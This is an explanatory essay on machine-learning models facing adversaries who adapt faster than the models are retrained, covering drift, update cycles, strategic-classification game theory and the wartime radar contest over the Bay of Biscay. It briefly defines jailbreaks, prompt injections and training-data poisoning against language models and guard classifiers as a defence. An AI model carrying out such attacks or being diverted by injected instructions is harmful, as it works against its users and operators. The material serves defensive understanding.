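# Deployed AI models facing adversaries who adapt faster than the models are retrained

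## How an opponent's adaptation differs from ordinary change in the data

A spam filter decides which incoming emails reach a person's inbox. Most filters today are machine-learning models, which learn to recognize spam from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. Suppose an email company releases a version on Monday that blocks most advertisements for "cheap" pills. The senders see from their test accounts that their messages no longer arrive, and on Tuesday they write "che4p" instead. That spelling appeared in no training example, so the messages get through until the company has collected some, trained the filter on them and released another version. Then the senders change the spelling again. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the source of the misspelling, calls this loop a reactive arms race, in which the designer responds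 to each trick only after it has worked.

The same race occurs wherever someone profits from a model's mistakes, such as in card-fraud detection, malware scanning, fake-account removal, military target recognition and, more recently, AI agents that read web pages and email and act on them. An adversary, or opponent, is a person, group or program that gains from a model's errors and changes its own behaviour to cause them. Not everyone who reacts to a model is an adversary. *Strategic Classification* (2015), a game-theoretic paper on people who adjust themselves to get a better decision, gives the example of a good student admitted to a good college, which benefits both.

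### Training, deployment and two kinds of error

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, divides a predictive model's life into a training stage, when it learns from labelled examples, and a deployment stage, when it makes predictions on new data. Many models stay fixed between releases, while their opponents can still change tactics.

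A deployed filter can let a harmful case through, which is a false negative, or flag a harmless one, which is a false positive. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Fawcett notes in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that a false negative merely irritates the user, while a false positive may destroy an important message without trace, and assumes in one calculation that a false positive is ten times as bad. Owners can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a company can't answer a new trick by blocking everything that resembles it.

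### Concept drift

A fixed model goes out of date even without opponents. The general name for this is concept drift: change over time in the data a model meets, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, write it as

P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+w}(X, y),

where X stands for an input's features, y for its correct label, t for a point in time and w for the interval over which the change shows. The joint probability P(X, y) factors in two ways, as P(y|X)P(X) and as P(X|y)P(y), and the usual forms of drift follow from which factor moves. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) lists three:

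- The inputs change: P(X) moves and P(y|X) does not. A weather model that its makers trained on autumn data starts to receive winter data.
- The class proportions change: P(y) moves and P(X|y) does not. Fawcett set one archive's spam from 2002 beside a single user's legitimate mail and found that the weekly share of spam ranged from about 67% to 99%.
- The correct answer for a given input changes: P(y|X) moves. The word "nigeria" was weak evidence of spam until a wave of advance-fee frauds made it strong evidence.

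Some authors use "concept drift" only for a change in P(y|X). The wider sense, any change in the joint distribution P(X, y), is more useful here because opponents can change any of its factors.

Drift also varies in pace. Khan and Sadaoui distinguish sudden change (the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on shopping), gradual change (old and new patterns mix for a while), incremental change (many small steps), and recurrent change (holiday spending). In all of these examples, the model does not affect the cause of the change.

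### Adversarial drift

Adversarial drift is concept drift that opponents cause by responding to the deployed model. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) gives it three characteristics: only the malicious class of inputs changes, the change depends on the deployed model because the opponent probes that model before trying to get past it, and the change is always meant to make that model fail. A different model would have provoked a different change, so the designer, unlike a weather forecaster, has some influence over future drift.

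A small calculation shows why such a change does so much harm. Say half of all mail is spam, and one legitimate message in a thousand has a certain harmless-looking form that no spam has. A well-trained filter correctly passes every message of that form. Then spammers rewrite one spam message in a hundred to match it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a message of that form is spam rises from zero to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%, so the filter is now wrong about most of the messages of that form that it passes. Khan and Sadaoui class a fraudster's change of tactics as a change in inputs only, but when the fraudster imitates honest customers, as the spammers here imitate legitimate senders, the correct answer for a given input changes too.

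Real spam partly fits this pattern. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, a 2010 conference paper, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six releases of SpamAssassin, an open-source filter. Except in the newest release, the rules introduced in each version matched less and less spam after that version came out. Version 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam of 2006 but less than 30% of the spam of 2007. This drop overstates how much spammers adapted, because the measure compares the versions with one another and one of them came out in 2009, when its developers could already see the later spam. The evidence on individual techniques is mixed. Spammers used HTML code to disguise words less often once filters caught it, though the decline began at the end of 2003, some months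 before SpamAssassin's own rules against it appeared. Illegal characters in subject lines became more common after a release that detected them. Some spammers adapt at once, while others keep using old software for years.

Opponents of larger systems also reorganize. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how, after years of pressure from defenders, the operators of Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign, split one high-volume operation into several smaller ones with different tactics.

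Unlike the sources of ordinary drift, an opponent also has a reason to hide the change. The usual drift detectors either track a model's error rate, which requires correct answers for recent inputs, or compare the statistics of new inputs with those of old ones, which produces many false alarms. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can drift in patterns that common detectors miss entirely.

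### The update cycle and the adaptation time

The update cycle is the whole time from an evasion's first use to a released fix. It has six stages:

1. noticing that something harmful is getting through;
2. diagnosing what has changed;
3. labelling, which means recording the correct answer for a set of new examples;
4. training a new version;
5. testing it;
6. releasing it wherever the model runs.

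Retraining itself, the fourth stage, is often not the longest. Noticing an attack takes time even with good instruments. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) charts a phishing attack, which used messages to trick people into giving up their passwords, that Facebook's system detected only in its eighth hour. Diagnosis matters because more data of the old sort may be useless. *Wild Patterns* (2017) recounts that spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005. More labelled words would not have helped a filter that examined only words.

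Labelling accounts for most of the delay in updating a model. Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* (2021) reports that collecting and labelling enough examples of a new type of harmful content takes several months, and that a system needing far fewer examples cut the company's adaptation time to weeks. In malware detection, *TESSERACT* (2024) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 objects a day by hand. Its own retraining experiment needed 201,490 labels, which would take nearly seven years at that pace. Companies therefore use labels from antivirus products, but these are also late. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) cites a measurement in which the products took about 19 days to detect the majority of threats. The same review reports a test in which a drift detector helped a great deal when correct labels arrived immediately, but when labels came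 one day late, the model did better overall without it. For a large language model, training may cause more of the delay than labelling, since it is also slow and expensive.

The counterpart to the update cycle is the adaptation time, which is how long an opponent needs after a release to find an evasion that works. It can be very short. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 account of Google's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, reports that the source and content of a determined spam campaign can change hourly. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) uses δ_P for the time and effort an attacker needs to degrade a model and δ_R for the time its owner needs to detect the damage and repair it. Designers harden a model before release to raise δ_P, and build alarms and quick retraining to lower δ_R. The two times together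 determine exposure, the share of time during which a working evasion exists and no fix has been released.

### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means altering an input so that a deployed model misjudges it, such as writing "che4p" for "cheap". Poisoning means feeding a model false or deliberately selected data so that its next version is worse. A good fix stops an evasion, but poisoning does its harm through the update itself, so a company that updates more often from whatever its users report also gives opponents more chances to influence the model.

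*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported masses of spam as legitimate. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless, and that a more focused attack, aimed at causing false positives, could stop a victim from receiving particular emails. Training data can also become mislabeled without an attack. Taylor and colleagues point out that if fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, most copies may enter the next training set as legitimate mail.

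Language models are vulnerable to both. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, and a prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content an AI agent reads, meant to divert it from its user's task. Jailbreaks and prompt injections both act on the deployed model. Meta screens for them with guard classifiers, which are small separate models that check a larger model's inputs or outputs. To guard against poisoning, it also filters known influence operations out of its training data. Guard classifiers are well suited to quick fixes because an owner can retrain them without changing the large model.

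### What alignment requires of such a model

For a model with opponents, alignment has two requirements. First, the system must keep doing what its principals intend while others try to make it do otherwise. Its principals are the people and organisations it acts for, such as the company that runs a filter and the users whose mail it sorts. Second, each update must preserve the system's intended behaviour and limits. For example, a filter retrained against a new fraud must still deliver bank statements, and an agent retrained against a new prompt injection must still ask before it spends money.

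Security writing has near equivalents of both. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as interference that forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives", which is a failure under attack. For updates, Bursztein advises running the new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic, and launching it only if it passes a regression test. The test checks that each new version correctly handles a fixed "golden" set of attacks and normal content, to find behaviour the update has broken.

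Rushing an update to keep up with opponents can harm what the update was meant to protect. Testing is the easiest stage to shorten because the time saved is visible before the damage is. Skipping label checks also saves time, but it lets poisoned data into training. Stein and colleagues argue for speed on the grounds that a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. This holds as long as the rushed fix affects only traffic connected with the attack. Facebook's system was making 25 billion checks a day in March 2011, presumably nearly all on harmless actions, so a fix that raised the false positive rate by one percentage point on all traffic would have added about 250 million mistakes a day.

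An update can also be worse than the old version at catching some attacks. SpamAssassin 3.3.0 dropped 253 rules and added 92, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that by 2010 some spammers had gone back to a tactic that the previous version caught better. The two releases were more than two years apart, so haste was not the cause, but a team with only two days would have had less chance of finding the weakness. A quick automated regression test reduces the conflict between speed and care, although it covers only the cases someone thought to include.

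### What each kind of evidence can show

Game theory derives what opponents and defenders would do from assumptions about their costs and the order of their moves. It can show which quantities matter, but their values have to come from observation. The contests in the history of electronic warfare are over, and historians can sometimes date both a device and the countermeasure to it, but people and factories did the adapting and no models were retrained. The war in Ukraine is current and adaptation there is fast, but many of the figures come from parties with a reason to slant them.

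Researchers with time-stamped data can train a model on older data, test it on newer data and measure how quickly its performance declines, though they can seldom tell how much of the decline opponents caused. Experiments with adaptive attackers identify the cause more clearly because the experimenter controls what changes, but the attackers have only the skill and patience that the experimenter can supply. Records of deployed systems cover real opponents with real money at stake, but they omit attacks that nobody detected. Meta gives this caution about its figures on misuse of its own AI models, saying that "what we observe is shaped by where and how we look".

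## What game theory says about who adapts faster

Game theory studies mathematically how people make choices when the results depend on what others choose, as a spam filter's owner and spammers do. Early models of this contest assume an order of moves. A later model derives the order from how fast each side adapts, with the surprising result that the slower side moves first.

### Filters that expect a response

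*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter's owner and a spammer. In the simplest version, the spammer could only add words to a message. Each added word cost one unit and each spam message that got through earned 20, so the spammer would add at most about 20 words. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the spammer reacted and all 481 afterwards.

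Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that took the added words into account. For each incoming message, it estimated the total probability of all the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into that one. It missed 93 of the altered messages and flagged none of the 2,412 legitimate ones, while the ordinary filter flagged two. Spammers now rarely sent unaltered spam, so a message that looked like unaltered spam was more likely to be legitimate. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the new filter missed 164 messages and the ordinary filter missed 408.

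These results favor the new filter because it moved last, while the spammer was still attacking the old one. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep taking turns, under some simplifying assumptions, the filter and the spammer never reached an equilibrium. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, and the next filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, so the following filter stopped treating them as suspicious, and the spammer began using them again. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports a similar failure in the Halving algorithm, which discards every candidate rule that a mistake refutes. The algorithm makes a limited number of mistakes on ordinary data, but it can keep making mistakes forever when people adjust their inputs in response to it.

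*Strategic Classification* avoids this loop by having the owner plan for people's response before release. The owner is the leader, who commits to a classifier first. The people it judges are the follower, who acts after seeing the classifier. The follower's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff given the leader's move. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best move, assuming the follower will best-respond, and that response. The leader's payoff at this equilibrium is its Stackelberg value.

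The model owner's best strategy is easy to describe when the cost of changing an input has a simple form. Suppose that changing x to y, as when parents buy books because a school counts the books in a household, costs max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, and that a favourable decision is worth 2. If the owner accepts everyone with c₂ of at least s, then everyone with c₁ above s − 2 ends up accepted. The owner should therefore raise the threshold by 2, the most that people will pay to be accepted. For general costs, even a close approximation to the best classifier is NP-hard to find, which means that no known algorithm can find one quickly for large problems.

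The same paper tested its method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. The method outperformed a standard classifier as soon as the simulated spammers did a small amount of gaming, even though its estimate of how hard gaming was for them was partly wrong.

### A threshold that allows for the response

A made-up example shows how much the choice of model can matter. A fraud model scores payments and blocks those at or above a threshold. Harmless payments have scores spread evenly from 0 to 4, and fraudulent payments have scores spread evenly from 5 to 9. Any threshold from 4 to 5 separates past data perfectly. Then the fraudsters learn to lower their scores by 2 points. At a threshold of 4, every fraudulent payment that used to score below 6 now gets through.

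| Threshold | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed in past data | Harmful cases missed after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, would choose 4.5 because it is the midpoint of the gap. Once fraudsters respond, a threshold of 4 catches more harmful cases than 4.5 without adding false positives. Between 3 and 4, each 0.1 reduction in the threshold catches another 2.5% of the harmful cases and flags another 2.5% of the harmless ones. If harmful and harmless cases are equally common, the best threshold is 4 when a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, as Fawcett assumed for email, and 3 when a miss is worse than a false positive.

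### The slower side leads

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) let both sides learn over time. The decision-maker chooses a model's parameters, θ, and the people the model judges, called agents, choose a change in their inputs, μ. Each side tries to keep its own average loss low, which is L(μ, θ) for the decision-maker and R(μ, θ) for the agents. The agents' best response to a model, μ_BR(θ), is the change that minimizes R, and the decision-maker's best response to a change, θ_BR(μ), is the model that minimizes L.

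If the decision-maker leads, it should choose the θ that minimizes L(μ_BR(θ), θ), its loss after the agents respond. If the agents lead, they should choose the μ that minimizes R(μ, θ_BR(μ)), their loss after the decision-maker retrains. Zrnic and colleagues call these two outcomes the decision-maker's equilibrium and the agents' equilibrium.

The agents update at a fixed pace, and a decision-maker is "proactive" if it updates more slowly than they do and "reactive" if it updates faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to fit their messages to it, so its owner has to choose it with their response in mind. If the filter instead retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their messages once a week, a spammer's clicks for the week depend on how the filter reacts to the new messages. The spammer then has to plan for that reaction. In both cases the slower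 side is the leader because it has to plan for the other side's response.

Two theorems make this precise. They divide time into epochs, each of which contains one update by the slower side and τ updates by the faster side. For the proactive case, Zrnic and colleagues use a decision-maker who tries small random changes to the model, observes the loss after the agents respond, and moves in directions that lower it. If the agents have time to respond fully, the total excess loss over T epochs, compared with the decision-maker's equilibrium, is at most

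C √d T^(3/4),

where d is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The average excess per epoch therefore shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4), and play converges to the decision-maker's equilibrium. In the reactive case, as τ and then T grow, both sides' average losses approach those at the agents' equilibrium.

In AI alignment research, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses this effect by updating a follower faster than a leader, which keeps the leader's estimate of the follower's response accurate.

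### Why a decision-maker may prefer to follow

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, following is never worse than leading, because the follower sees the other side's move before choosing. Most contests over a classifier are not zero-sum, and in those, either side can do better by leading or by following. Zrnic and colleagues found common cases in which both sides do better when those being classified lead.

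In a linear regression example, both sides can do better when the agents lead. The agents want high predictions and can shift their features by a distance of up to B. Suppose B = 2 and the true coefficients are scaled to length 1. If the decision-maker leads and the agents respond, the agents shift by the full 2, which raises their average prediction by 0.4 and adds 0.4 to the decision-maker's loss. If the agents lead, they shift by only 1, because the decision-maker responds by retraining the model to rely less on features that agents have shifted a lot. Their average prediction then rises by 0.5, and the decision-maker's loss rises by only 0.25. When B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

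Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, a classifier that outputs a probability, when only the agents who deserve a negative decision can alter their features. Whatever the original data, neither side does worse when the agents lead, and for some data both do strictly better. Their simulations used 100 data points and 50,000 epochs, with 200 fast updates per epoch. With B = 2, both sides did better with the agents leading when potential cheaters were 90% or 50% of the population. With cheaters at 10%, or with B = 1, the order made no difference in the long run. A second set of simulations, which penalized agents for each shift instead of limiting its size, gave a similar pattern.

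The benefit may be small in practice. Fraud is rare among card payments, so card fraud resembles the simulations in which the order made no difference. The agents in this model also all make the same shift, as if they were a single adversary. Thousands of competing spammers have less reason to hold back, because each keeps the profit from overusing a trick but shares the losses with the others when the filter is retrained.

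### Choosing a model when updates are slow

A defender that cannot update quickly is forced to be the leader. Its opponents will finish responding long before the next release, so it should compare candidate models by how well they perform after opponents have adapted, rather than on past data.

A defender can't rely on trial and error in deployment to find its best option. Under the T^(−1/4) bound, halving the guaranteed average excess takes 16 times as many epochs. Sixteen releases at 12-week intervals take more than three and a half years, and the opponents' options would change in that time.

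Developers can instead simulate the adversary's response before release. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) does this by training a model, then repeatedly computing an evasion for each harmful training example, adding the new evasions to the training data and retraining. The process stops when no new evasions appear, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in the experiments. The model's training loss is then an upper bound on its loss after adversaries respond, at least on the training data.

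The guarantee holds only if the simulated opponent is as good as the real ones. It also fails if the developer reduces the weight of the added examples to restore the original balance between harmful and harmless cases.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The theorem on proactive decision-makers requires the loss after the response to be convex, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point. The loss is convex in the linear and logistic examples but not for neural networks in general. Without convexity, Zrnic and colleagues prove only that their method reaches a local optimum, which may be far from the best model.

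Both theorems also assume a large difference in speed and a decision-maker who knows the agents' pace. They do not apply to a contest in which a fix takes ten days and a new evasion takes eight. A model may also lead against opponents who change tactics every day while following others who change them every year. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if the agents can choose their pace too, both sides may slow down in order to lead, which might prevent any interaction at all.

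Another assumption is that agents learn without regret, meaning that their average result eventually becomes at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. Some real opponents don't learn this well, such as the spammers who kept using old software for years. A defender who prepares for them to adapt fully accepts extra false positives without any benefit.

Later work on such learners is fairly encouraging for a slow defender who knows the right model. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, a leader can get almost its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that if the leader repeats its Stackelberg strategy, the learner faces a constant environment and converges to its best response. But *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example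 with two learners in which the leader gets less than its Stackelberg value. Finding the right strategy can also be very slow. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions when the opponent uses a common type of learning algorithm.

No-regret learners still respond to the past, while some opponents plan ahead and manipulate a fast learner. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and came back once fares had risen. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, show that deliberate delay can limit this. If the learner waits D rounds before using what it observes, and the opponent values each round at γ times the one before, the opponent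 will sacrifice at most

ε = γ^D / (1 − γ)

in any round to mislead it, where the largest possible payoff in a round is 1. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 20 rounds guarantees nothing, since ε is above 1, but a delay of 50 rounds brings ε down to about 0.05. The delay would help against a patient opponent who plants misleading data, as in poisoning. Against a spammer who abandons each account after a day, it would mostly give current evasions longer to work.

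Information can matter as much as speed. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who both rationally choose learning algorithms for long-run play. If one player knows both sides' payoffs and the other has only partial information, there is always an equilibrium in which the informed player gets its Stackelberg value, the best payoff it could get as a leader who commits to a strategy first. In some games, no equilibrium gives the less informed player its Stackelberg value, however long they play. When neither fully knows the payoffs, even the less informed player may come out ahead. A defender with only a rough idea of its opponents' payoffs from evasion therefore can't count on the leader's payoff just because it adapts slowly.

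Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that people know the classifier and respond to it perfectly. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) cites work by Jagadeesan and colleagues on noisy responses and by Ghalme and colleagues on people who must work out a hidden classifier.

### Gaming, malice and competing defenders

*Strategic Classification* defines gaming as behaviour that is "not dishonest or against the rules", which does not fit card fraud. But the mathematics depends more on the opponent's goal than on its honesty. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) distinguishes opponents who want only to mislead the model from those who want a particular label. A spammer wants the label "legitimate" and gains nothing when the filter blocks a bank statement, while a saboteur may gain from that error as well as from spam getting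 through.

Training a model against an opponent who gains from any error lowers its accuracy, even when the real opponent gains only from certain errors. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) measured this loss on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. An ordinary model classified 93.1% of unaltered images correctly. A model trained against an opponent who gains from any error classified 79.8% of unaltered images correctly and 45.5% under attack by that opponent. Its accuracy averaged 69.9% against opponents who wanted one particular wrong label for each class. Training against only the errors that opponents want can recover some of the lost accuracy, but it leaves the model more vulnerable to an opponent whose goals the developer has misjudged.

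The value of speed also depends on the adversary's goals. If the adversary only wants to harm the defender, the contest is zero-sum, so a defender fast enough to respond to the adversary's moves does at least as well as one who commits first. If the adversary wants something else, the defender may do better by responding or by committing first.

Faster updates can even hurt the defenders. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models many competing banks that each set a medium or a high bar for loans and switch to whichever pays better. Banks with a medium bar can't detect faked applications. Banks with a high bar reject the fakes, but also turn away good applicants who make no extra effort. In the banks' worst stable outcome, every bank uses the medium bar and every weak applicant fakes. With the paper's figures for an 85% share of good applicants,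 a bank then earns an average of 9.5 units per application, compared with 17 if every bank used the high bar and every good applicant made the effort.

The worst outcome followed from 30% of starting conditions when banks and applicants adapted at the same speed, and from 52% when banks adapted five times as fast. A possible reason, based on the equations, is that fast banks see they are losing good customers by being strict and lower their standards before those customers have learned to meet them. Couto and colleagues note that this does not entirely agree with Zrnic and colleagues' results, and suggest that the difference may come from having many decision-makers instead of one. The percentages depend on a very simple model, but the mechanism could apply wherever companies compete for the same honest users.

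### Exposure

The theorems describe the long-run outcome of a contest, but a model's owner also needs to know how much of the year the model has an unfixed vulnerability. The following arithmetic is deliberately simplified and does not come from any of these papers.

Let a be the adaptation time and r the update cycle. Suppose each release closes every known evasion. Opponents need time a to find a new one, which then works for time r, until the next fix comes out. Each round lasts a + r in total, so

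exposure = r / (a + r).

If a and r vary from round to round, the same formula gives the long-run share when a and r stand for their averages.

If attackers take 6 weeks to adapt and the update cycle is 2 weeks, exposure is 2/8, or 25%. If they take 1 week and the cycle is 12 weeks, exposure is 12/13, or 92%. Halving that cycle to 6 weeks could take a lot of money and effort but would only lower exposure to 6/7, or 86%. To reach 50%, the owner would have to release a fix within a week of each new evasion.

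Exposure depends only on the ratio of a to r, so making the model twice as hard to evade, with a at 2 weeks and r still at 12, also brings exposure to 86%. This takes about 3.7 releases a year instead of 7.4, so there are half as many updates that could break something that worked.

Exposure also shows how much a defender should sacrifice for a model that does well after the response. The average loss over time is

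(1 − exposure) × loss before the response + exposure × loss after it.

When r is much longer than a, nearly all the weight falls on the loss after the adversary responds, which is the loss a Stackelberg leader minimizes. In the fraud example, suppose each fix undoes the fraudsters' current trick and they then find another worth 2 points. At 92% exposure, a threshold of 4.5 misses about 35% of fraud on average. Halving the update cycle reduces this to 32%, while lowering the threshold to 4 reduces it to 23% without adding false positives. A threshold of 3 would eliminate the remaining misses but flag a quarter of harmless payments. At 25% exposure, a threshold of 4 misses only about 6% of fraud, so lowering it to 3 would prevent much less fraud for the same false positives.

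The formula leaves out several things that would raise exposure. With several opponents, exposure begins as soon as the quickest one succeeds, and the others may copy the method. Opponents can prepare their next evasion while the current one still works, which could bring *a* close to zero. Old evasions can return if a new version no longer catches them, and an evasion that nobody notices doesn't get fixed. But many evasions are partial, and the formula counts them as full exposure. An evasion that gets 5% of harmful cases through does far less damage than one that gets everything through.

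## Radar and its countermeasures from 1942 to 1972

The formula for exposure depends on how long opponents take to find an evasion and how long the other side takes to stop it from working, and both times can only be learned from observation. Historians can establish both times for several contests over radar, which finds objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. People endangered by radar responded with countermeasures, devices or tactics that reduce the effect of the other side's sensor or weapon.

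The most closely measured of these contests took place over the Bay of Biscay, off western France, from 1942 to 1944. Allied aircraft searched the bay for German submarines (U-boats) trying to cross it unseen. The aircraft were in the position of a company using a spam filter, with the U-boats as the spammers.

### Searching for submarines in the Bay of Biscay

U-boats based in occupied France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach Allied shipping in the Atlantic. They could not make the whole crossing underwater because they had to surface to run their diesel engines and recharge their batteries. British aircraft began patrolling the bay in September 1941, and by December the U-boats were surfacing only at night.

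Radar could find a surfaced U-boat in the dark, but it lost the echo in the last mile, just when the crew needed to aim. McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, recounts how Humphrey Leigh, a British squadron leader, went outside official channels to develop a searchlight for the final approach. In June 1942, bombers carrying Leigh's searchlight and the Mark II radar, which used waves about 1.5 metres long, began patrolling at night.

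The Germans answered with a receiver that picked up the radar's signal and warned the U-boat's crew to dive. A U-boat could detect an aircraft's radar from farther away than the aircraft could detect the U-boat. The strength of a radar signal when it reaches the target is proportional to 1/R², where R is the distance, but the echo also has to travel back, so its strength at the radar is proportional to 1/R⁴. In the spring of 1942, the Germans had recovered a Mark II set from the wreck of a bomber in Tunisia. They adapted a French receiver, known as Metox after one of its manufacturers, and began using it that September.

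False alarms were worse for U-boats than for patrol aircraft. An aircraft lost little by investigating a doubtful echo because it was going to fly all night anyway. A U-boat that dived for no reason stopped charging its batteries and took longer to cross.

*Offensive Search*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's (1946) report on antisubmarine warfare, compares U-boat sightings with U-boat crossings. From June to September 1942, aircraft made 43 sightings per 100 crossings. From October to January, when U-boats were using Metox receivers, aircraft made 13 per 100, although they flew slightly more hours. In February and March 1943, the Allies introduced radar with a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, which Metox could not pick up. From February to July, aircraft made 60 sightings per 100 crossings. In June and July, sightings slightly outnumbered crossings, which was possible because aircraft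 could sight the same U-boat twice.

The U-boats took about three months to adapt, from the first night patrols in June to the first Metox sets in September. The Allies' update cycle was about five months, from September to February. The exposure would therefore be 5/8, or 63%, though Metox was only a partial evasion. The update cycle would have been much longer if the British had waited for Metox before starting work on the new radar, which was made possible by an improved magnetron that was already almost three years old.

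Karl Dönitz, the German submarine commander, could change tactics by radio while his boats were at sea. In April 1943 he ordered U-boats to cross the Bay of Biscay on the surface by day and fight off aircraft with their guns. In June he had them cross in groups, because one aircraft carried only enough weapons to destroy one U-boat. The British responded by flying in loose formation, so that an aircraft that found a group could call in others. Dönitz then ordered the boats to stay submerged as much as possible. In the last five months of 1943, according to Sternhell and Thorndike's chapter *Sixth Period*, air patrols achieved only a fifth of what they had in the preceding six months, despite more flying. The drop was partly because U-boat crossings fell from about 100 a month to 45.

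### The sweep rate

Sightings alone are a poor measure of how well aircraft search, because they also rise when the aircraft fly more hours or more U-boats enter the bay. Wartime researchers corrected for both with the operational sweep rate:

sweep rate = sightings / (flying hours × U-boats per square mile).

The sweep rate is the area, in square miles, that a searcher who never missed a U-boat would have to cover each hour to make as many sightings as the aircraft did. In August 1942, aircraft flew 3,200 hours and made 37 sightings, while an average of 5.35 U-boats were in the bay's 130,000 square miles. The sweep rate was therefore 37 / (3,200 × 5.35 / 130,000), or about 281 square miles per hour.

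The rates below follow from the monthly figures in McCue's book, with numbers of U-boats from Dönitz's war diary.

| Month | Flying hours | Average U-boats present | Sightings | Sweep rate | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1942 | 3,200 | 5.35 | 37 | 281 | Night patrols with Mark II radar |
| November 1942 | 4,600 | 8.87 | 19 | 61 | Metox in use |
| May 1943 | 5,350 | 11.35 | 98 | 210 | 10-centimetre radar in use |
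| August 1943 | 7,000 | 5.52 | 7 | 24 | U-boats mostly submerged |
| January 1944 | 5,000 | 11.32 | 22 | 51 | First receivers for 10-centimetre radar in use |

The Allies did not have Dönitz's diary during the war, and they underestimated how many U-boats were in the bay. For May 1943 their estimate was 8, which would have put the sweep rate at 298 instead of 210. McCue explains that the U-boats had begun to spend more time underwater, where they travelled slowly, so each one stayed in the bay longer than the Allies assumed. The owner of a fraud model can make the same mistake if they don't know how much fraud there is, because a method of hiding fraud also makes the model look better than it is.

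### How quickly an innovation lost its effect

McCue wanted to know how the sweep rate typically changed after either side introduced an innovation. The seasons complicated this because British radars tended to arrive in spring, when longer days made searching easier anyway, and German countermeasures tended to arrive in autumn. McCue therefore removed the yearly cycle from 24 months of sweep rates. The remaining changes still coincided with new equipment and tactics.

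Next, McCue gave each innovation a value of 1 in the month it appeared, or spread that value over several months if it came in gradually. Call this series x and the adjusted sweep rate y. If every innovation by one side has the same effect, which unfolds over the following months as h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on, then apart from random variation

y(t) = h(0)x(t) + h(1)x(t − 1) + h(2)x(t − 2) + …

A Fourier transform, which separates a series into waves of different frequencies, turns this sum into a multiplication. McCue therefore divided the transform of the covariance between x and y by the transform of the covariance of x with itself, then reversed the transform to get h, the average response to a single innovation.

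British radars raised the sweep rate at first, and German innovations lowered it, but both effects reached zero after one to two months and then reversed. The sweep rate then swung back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts. Over the whole period, the responses favoured the British. McCue separately estimated that the response to Dönitz's submergence orders lasted much better than the average response to German innovations.

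The timing is uncertain because the estimate for British innovations is based on only two radars. Without the seasonal adjustment, Metox's effect does not appear to wear off so soon, since the sweep rate stayed at about 60 from October 1942 to January 1943. The adjustment may also have removed part of the effect of innovations that happened to follow the seasons.

The effect of new equipment or a new tactic can fade even if the other side does nothing new. McCue suggests that crews may become overconfident in the equipment or stop following the tactic. Dönitz ordered maximum submergence in 1942 and had to repeat the order in 1943, although he had never withdrawn it.

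### Months of wrong diagnoses

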